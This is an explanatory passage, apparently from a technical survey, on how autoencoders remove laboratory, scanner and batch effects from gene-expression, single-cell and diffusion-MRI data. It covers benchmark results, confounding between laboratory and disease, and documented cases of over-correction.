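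In text-to-image generators, the edit can also be applied to the prompt's vectors before the image is generated. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder with the biographies from Bias in Bios, finds a gender direction among its features and moves each prompt's vectors towards neutral. *ESSI* measures removal in the finished images as well as in the edited layer, because later parts of the generator can reintroduce the concept.

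## Removing laboratory and scanner effects from biological and medical data

Measurements of cells and tissues depend on the laboratory, the reagents and the machine as well as the biology. Samples processed together are called a batch, and technical differences between batches are called batch effects. *Harmonization of diffusion MRI on healthy subjects using NeuroCombat and LongCombat* notes that differences between brain scanners can be of the same order of magnitude as biological differences.

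In *Adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for learning robust gene expression embeddings*, Dincer, Janizek and Lee (2020) plotted breast cancer samples from two studies along the first two principal components, and the samples formed separate clusters by study. When they trained a plain autoencoder on the same data, 78% of the numbers in its code correlated significantly with the study a sample came from. Minimizing squared error favors keeping whatever varies most in the data, which here was the difference between studies.

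Since the unwanted attribute is technical, there is usually no attacker trying to recover it. Users want to compare samples from different sources, and many need corrected measurements in the original units rather than a latent code.

### An adversarial autoencoder for gene expression

Gene expression data record how active each gene is in a sample. Dincer and colleagues train an autoencoder on such data against a classifier that predicts the source of the sample from the code:

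1. Train the autoencoder alone to minimize the reconstruction error.
2. Train the classifier alone on the resulting codes.
3. Alternate between the two. With the classifier fixed, update the autoencoder to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² − λL_c, where L_c is the classifier's loss. Then fix the autoencoder and train the classifier for an epoch.

They set λ to 1, which they believed was a reasonable balance. The decoder receives only the code, so reconstruction and removal conflict.

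The main data set combines 1,139 breast cancer samples from five studies and covers 13,018 genes. To keep the network small, Dincer and colleagues grouped the genes into 1,000 clusters and used the cluster centres as input, which the network reduces to a code of 100 numbers.

For the main test, they trained the autoencoder on four studies and fitted two linear models to its codes. One predicted whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects treatment, and the other predicted the cancer's grade from 1 to 3. They tested both models on held-out samples from the four studies and on the fifth study, and repeated the training ten times. They compared the method with a plain autoencoder and with three standard corrections, each followed by an autoencoder. The best known of these corrections, ComBat, adjusts the average and spread of each gene's values in each batch.

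On samples from the four training studies, the adversarial autoencoder was barely better than its competitors at predicting receptors and worse than others at predicting grade. On the fifth study, it was best at both. A predictor trained on a plain code can probably use differences between the training studies as a shortcut that doesn't work on a new study.

The second data set has 672 brain tumours, and Dincer and colleagues removed the patient's sex. They fitted a model on women's codes to distinguish an aggressive tumour type from a less aggressive one, tested it on men, and then did the reverse. Their method beat all competitors in both directions. It also beat the plain autoencoder when they removed age and tested on patients of different ages. They had trained the autoencoder on all the patients, so these tests show only that the prediction model transfers to a new group.

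The evidence that the codes no longer contain the source is weaker. It consists of the training classifier's chance-level performance and plots in which the studies overlap. The mouse experiments by Paul and colleagues showed that a new attacker can recover a good deal of information after the training classifier has failed.

Dincer and colleagues suggest that a denoising autoencoder could reduce overfitting on small data sets. The later *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal* uses two classifiers to remove the effects of the medical centre and the scanner together. MOBER, another later design, described in *Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles*, keeps the classifier and adds a conditional decoder, which receives the sample's source (a cell line, a patient or a tumour grown in an animal). The encoder can therefore remove the source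 without preventing the decoder from reconstructing the sample.

### Conditional autoencoders for single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules of each gene in each cell. scVI (single-cell variational inference), a prominent method for such data, is a variational autoencoder with a conditional decoder. *Synthetic single cell RNA sequencing data from small pilot studies* writes out its training objective. With c as the batch label, the loss is the average of

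−log p(x | z, l, c) + KL(q(z | x, c) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(l | x, c) ‖ p(l))

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the observed counts are likely under the probability distribution the decoder predicts. The number l represents how thoroughly the procedure sampled the cell's RNA. The other two terms are compression penalties, which grow as the distributions of z and l for a cell move away from fixed reference distributions.

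scVI has no separate removal term. Like the 2018 method of Moyer and colleagues, it relies on compression and the conditional decoder to keep the batch out of the code. A related method, trVAE, adds an MMD penalty. Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026), in *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration*, conclude from earlier benchmarks that the basic design already corrects batch effects reasonably well.

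*Probabilistic harmonization and annotation of single‐cell transcriptomics data with deep generative models* (Xu, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) introduces scANVI, an extension of scVI that uses cell-type labels where they exist. In scANVI, the reference distribution of z depends on the cell type, which helps keep different types apart.

The user gets corrected data by decoding every cell with the same batch label. Suppose laboratory A's procedure detects one gene twice as well as laboratory B's. The table gives invented counts per 10,000 molecules and assumes a perfect model.

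| Cell | Laboratory | Measured | Decoded as A | Decoded as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | B | 15 | 30 | 15 |

In the measured data, the gene looks most active in cell 1. When the user gives every cell the same label, the gene's activity comes out equal in cells 1 and 2 and highest in cell 3, whichever label the user picks.

The scvi-tools documentation *Counterfactual prediction* warns that such predictions are trustworthy only if the training data contain similar cells from the chosen batch. If laboratory B never measured liver cells, decoding a liver cell as if it came from B is extrapolation. The decoder still returns numbers, with no indication that they are unreliable.

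### How the field scores the trade-off

Xu and colleagues describe two somewhat opposing goals. Cells from different batches should mix, so that each cell's nearest neighbours come from all the batches. Each batch should also keep the structure it had on its own. Shuffling all the cells at random mixes the batches but destroys their structure, much as collapse does.

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, built the standard benchmark, scIB, around these goals. It has 14 measures in two groups. The batch-removal measures include how evenly batches mix among a cell's neighbours. The biological measures include whether clusters still match cell types, whether rare types stay separate and whether developing cells stay in the right order. The total is

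0.4 × batch removal + 0.6 × biological conservation

Suppose one method scores 0.90 for batch removal and 0.50 for preserving biology, and another scores 0.60 and 0.75. With weights of 0.4 for batch removal and 0.6 for biology, their totals are 0.66 and 0.69, so the second ranks higher. With equal weights, the first would rank higher, at 0.70 to 0.675. Under the original weights, shuffled cells with perfect mixing and no biology left would still get 0.40, so the two scores are worth reading separately.

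Luecken and colleagues tested 16 methods on 13 tasks with more than 1.2 million cells in total. On real RNA data, scANVI, scVI and Scanorama performed best. Scanorama aligns similar cells across batches without an autoencoder. scANVI and scVI use neural networks, but so do trVAE, DESC and SAUCIE, which did poorly. Scaling every gene to the same variance beforehand improved batch removal in 79% of comparisons but worsened the preservation of biological variation in 72%.

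Correction can also make data worse. On RNA and simulated data, 85% of the results were better than the uncorrected data, compared with only 27% on data about which parts of a cell's DNA are accessible.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

The scVI family still does well in most comparisons that use this kind of scoring. *Mapping a differentiation architecture for hard tissue mineralization with large-scale single-cell atlases* compared 19 method configurations on cells from teeth, and scANVI had the highest total score. *Systematic benchmarking and optimal strategy selection of cross-species integration methods* compared 13 methods for combining data from different species. Among these, scANVI had a clear advantage when there were several species, and scVI was among those with stable results.

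scANVI receives cell-type labels, and much of the biological score measures whether cell types stay separate. The cross-species benchmark describes this as possibly unfair. scVI doesn't use the labels, so its results are better evidence for the conditional autoencoder itself.

*Batch Integration*, by Mueller, Luecken and colleagues, is a continuously updated benchmark of 24 methods on 17 measures. scANVI and scVI rank first and second on one measure of whether cell types found in few batches stay recognizable, but 14th and 15th of the 19 methods with results on one measure of batch mixing. These rankings are provisional because about 41% of the expected results are missing, and some methods have results for only one of the six data sets.

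Two other publications favour different methods. *scDecorr* introduces a method that learns by making the numbers in its code less correlated. In its developers' tests, the method averaged 0.973 for biological conservation, and the next best, SCALEX, averaged 0.818. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, found that scVI often altered the data considerably. They recommend only Harmony, which adjusts principal components and has no decoder. Their standard is stricter than scIB's in one respect, because a method can keep cell types apart and still distort the data in other ways.

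### Converting brain scans between scanners

Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through tissue, which shows the direction of nerve fibres in the brain. In *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization*, Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2020) used a conditional autoencoder to convert these scans from one scanner to another. Their test was unusually good because each of the 15 volunteers had been scanned on two machines, Prisma and Connectom, with two protocols on each, so they could compare a converted scan with a real scan of the same person.

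The network works on patches of seven voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan). The encoder turns the 637 numbers that describe a patch into a noisy code of 32 numbers, and the decoder receives this code and the scanner label. The loss includes the compression penalty that Moyer's group proposed in 2018 and a term from a classifier that tries to identify the scanner from the reconstruction. Only testing requires pairs of scans from the same person, so ordinary collections of scans would be enough for training.

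The table gives errors on five people whom Moyer and colleagues kept out of training. Each figure is the typical error divided by the average true value. The number after a scanner's name is how many directions its protocol measures.

| Conversion and measure | Earlier method | Model for one pair | Model for all four set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectom 30 to Prisma 30: directionality | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
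| Connectom 30 to Prisma 30: overall water movement | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Prisma 30 to Connectom 60: directionality | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Prisma 30 to Connectom 60: overall water movement | 5.97 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The autoencoder was much more accurate than the earlier method, but the comparison does not include unconverted scans, so it doesn't show how much users gain by converting. For another measure, kurtosis, the conversion to Prisma 30 had an average error of 337% of the true value in each voxel, almost entirely from overestimating small values. Moyer and colleagues advise caution where small values matter.

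They also trained new attackers to identify the scanner from the code of a single patch, with and without the compression terms.

| Set-ups | Chance | Full method | Without the 2018 penalty | Without any compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma 30 and Connectom 30 | 50% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| Prisma 30 and Prisma 60 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| Prisma 30 and Connectom 60 | 50% | 63% | 68% | 85% |
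| All four | 25% | 41% | 41% | 62% |

Most of the codes still reveal something about the scanner, and a whole scan would reveal much more than one patch. If an attacker identifies the scanner correctly for 61% of patches and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 patches would be correct about 99% of the time. Patches from the same brain share many features, so the vote's real accuracy would be lower, but 61% per patch is still not close to complete removal.

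The ordinary compression term of a variational autoencoder accounted for much of the reduction in the attackers' accuracy. Removing the 2018 penalty raised that accuracy by at most 5 points, while removing both terms raised it by up to 22. This supports scVI's design, which has only the ordinary term.

Unexpectedly, the two compression terms together also made every conversion between dissimilar set-ups more accurate, but made conversions between the two similar set-ups less accurate. This loss was slight in the model for one pair of set-ups and much larger in the model for all four. Removing the attribute can improve accuracy here because the aim is to predict a scan from another machine, and details of the original machine are of no use in that prediction.

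Small patches limit the method, since a network that processes seven voxels at a time can't correct a bias that spreads across the whole brain. Errors remained high at the front and back of the brain in the conversion to Connectom 60. Moyer and colleagues tested only white matter.

### When the laboratory and the disease coincide

All these methods treat any difference between batches as technical. Suppose a gene's normal level is 10, a disease adds 2, and laboratory A's procedure adds 3. If A measured all the patients and laboratory B all the controls, the data show 15 for patients and 10 for controls. The difference of 5 could come from the disease, the laboratory or both, and no calculation on these data can determine which. A code that is independent of the laboratory is then also independent of the disease, so it can't predict the disease better than chance.

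If the decoder is conditional, the reconstruction error doesn't show that information about the disease has been lost. The decoder returns 15 when given "A" and 10 when given "B", so the error is zero even though the code contains nothing about the disease. Decoding everyone as B then gives 10 for every patient, and they all look healthy in the corrected data. An ordinary decoder, which isn't given the label, would have an error of at least 6.25 here, but the error would be the same if the whole difference between A and B were technical.

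Partial overlap causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose laboratories A and B measured the same number of people, but 80% of A's were patients, compared with 20% of B's. A simple correction subtracts each laboratory's average, which is 14.6 for A and 10.4 for B.

| Group | Share of all samples | Measured | Minus the laboratory's average | Minus the true laboratory effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
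| Patients, A | 40% | 15 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Controls, A | 10% | 13 | −1.6 | 10 |
| Patients, B | 10% | 12 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Controls, B | 40% | 10 | −0.4 | 10 |

After the simple correction, patients average 0.64 and controls −0.64, a difference of 1.28, so more than a third of the disease's real effect of 2 has been lost. The full effect remains in the last column, which is calculated by comparing the laboratories among people with the same diagnosis (15 − 12 or 13 − 10). This requires diagnosis labels and some patients and controls at both laboratories. These corrected values still show which laboratory is more likely, because they show who is ill, so full independence from the laboratory would be the wrong goal.

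### Documented over-correction

The Human Lung Cell Atlas combined 14 data sets. Li and colleagues report that two cell types identified in the original studies, megakaryocytes and regulatory T cells, became indistinguishable from other cells after integration. The atlas team had chosen its integration method by testing ten methods with scIB on 372,111 cells, as described in *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease*.

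A rare cell type is easy to lose because it has little effect on an average over all cells. If a type makes up 0.1% of the cells and merging it with its neighbours adds 100 to the squared error of each of its cells, the average squared error rises by only 0.1. Some biological scores in scIB give rare types extra weight, but only if someone has already labelled them.

Luecken and colleagues also found that two methods merged lung endothelial cells from the airways with those from the tissue where gas exchange takes place, although the two groups have different functions. In a task that combined human and mouse immune cells, the methods that successfully mixed the species also lost finer differences between cell types. One of them merged neutrophils, a mature type of white blood cell, with several kinds of immature cells. scGen, an autoencoder that uses cell-type labels, kept differences between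 neutrophil states that had their own labels, but it tended to remove differences that the labels left out.

Over-correction can be minor. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) applied Harmony to vectors from microscope images of cells treated with different substances. In the data set with strong batch effects and weak biological signals, the biological score fell by 0.007 on average and 0.018 in the worst case.

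Whether a difference counts as technical also depends on the research question. Li and colleagues point out that researchers looking for cell types that everyone shares would want to remove differences between donors, while those studying how people vary would want to keep them. Luecken and colleagues suggest that when batch effects are very strong, it may be better not to correct the data. Researchers can instead analyse the raw measurements with a statistical model that includes the batch as a variable. Such a model still can't separate the effects of a disease from those of a laboratory if one laboratory measured all the patients and another measured all the controls.
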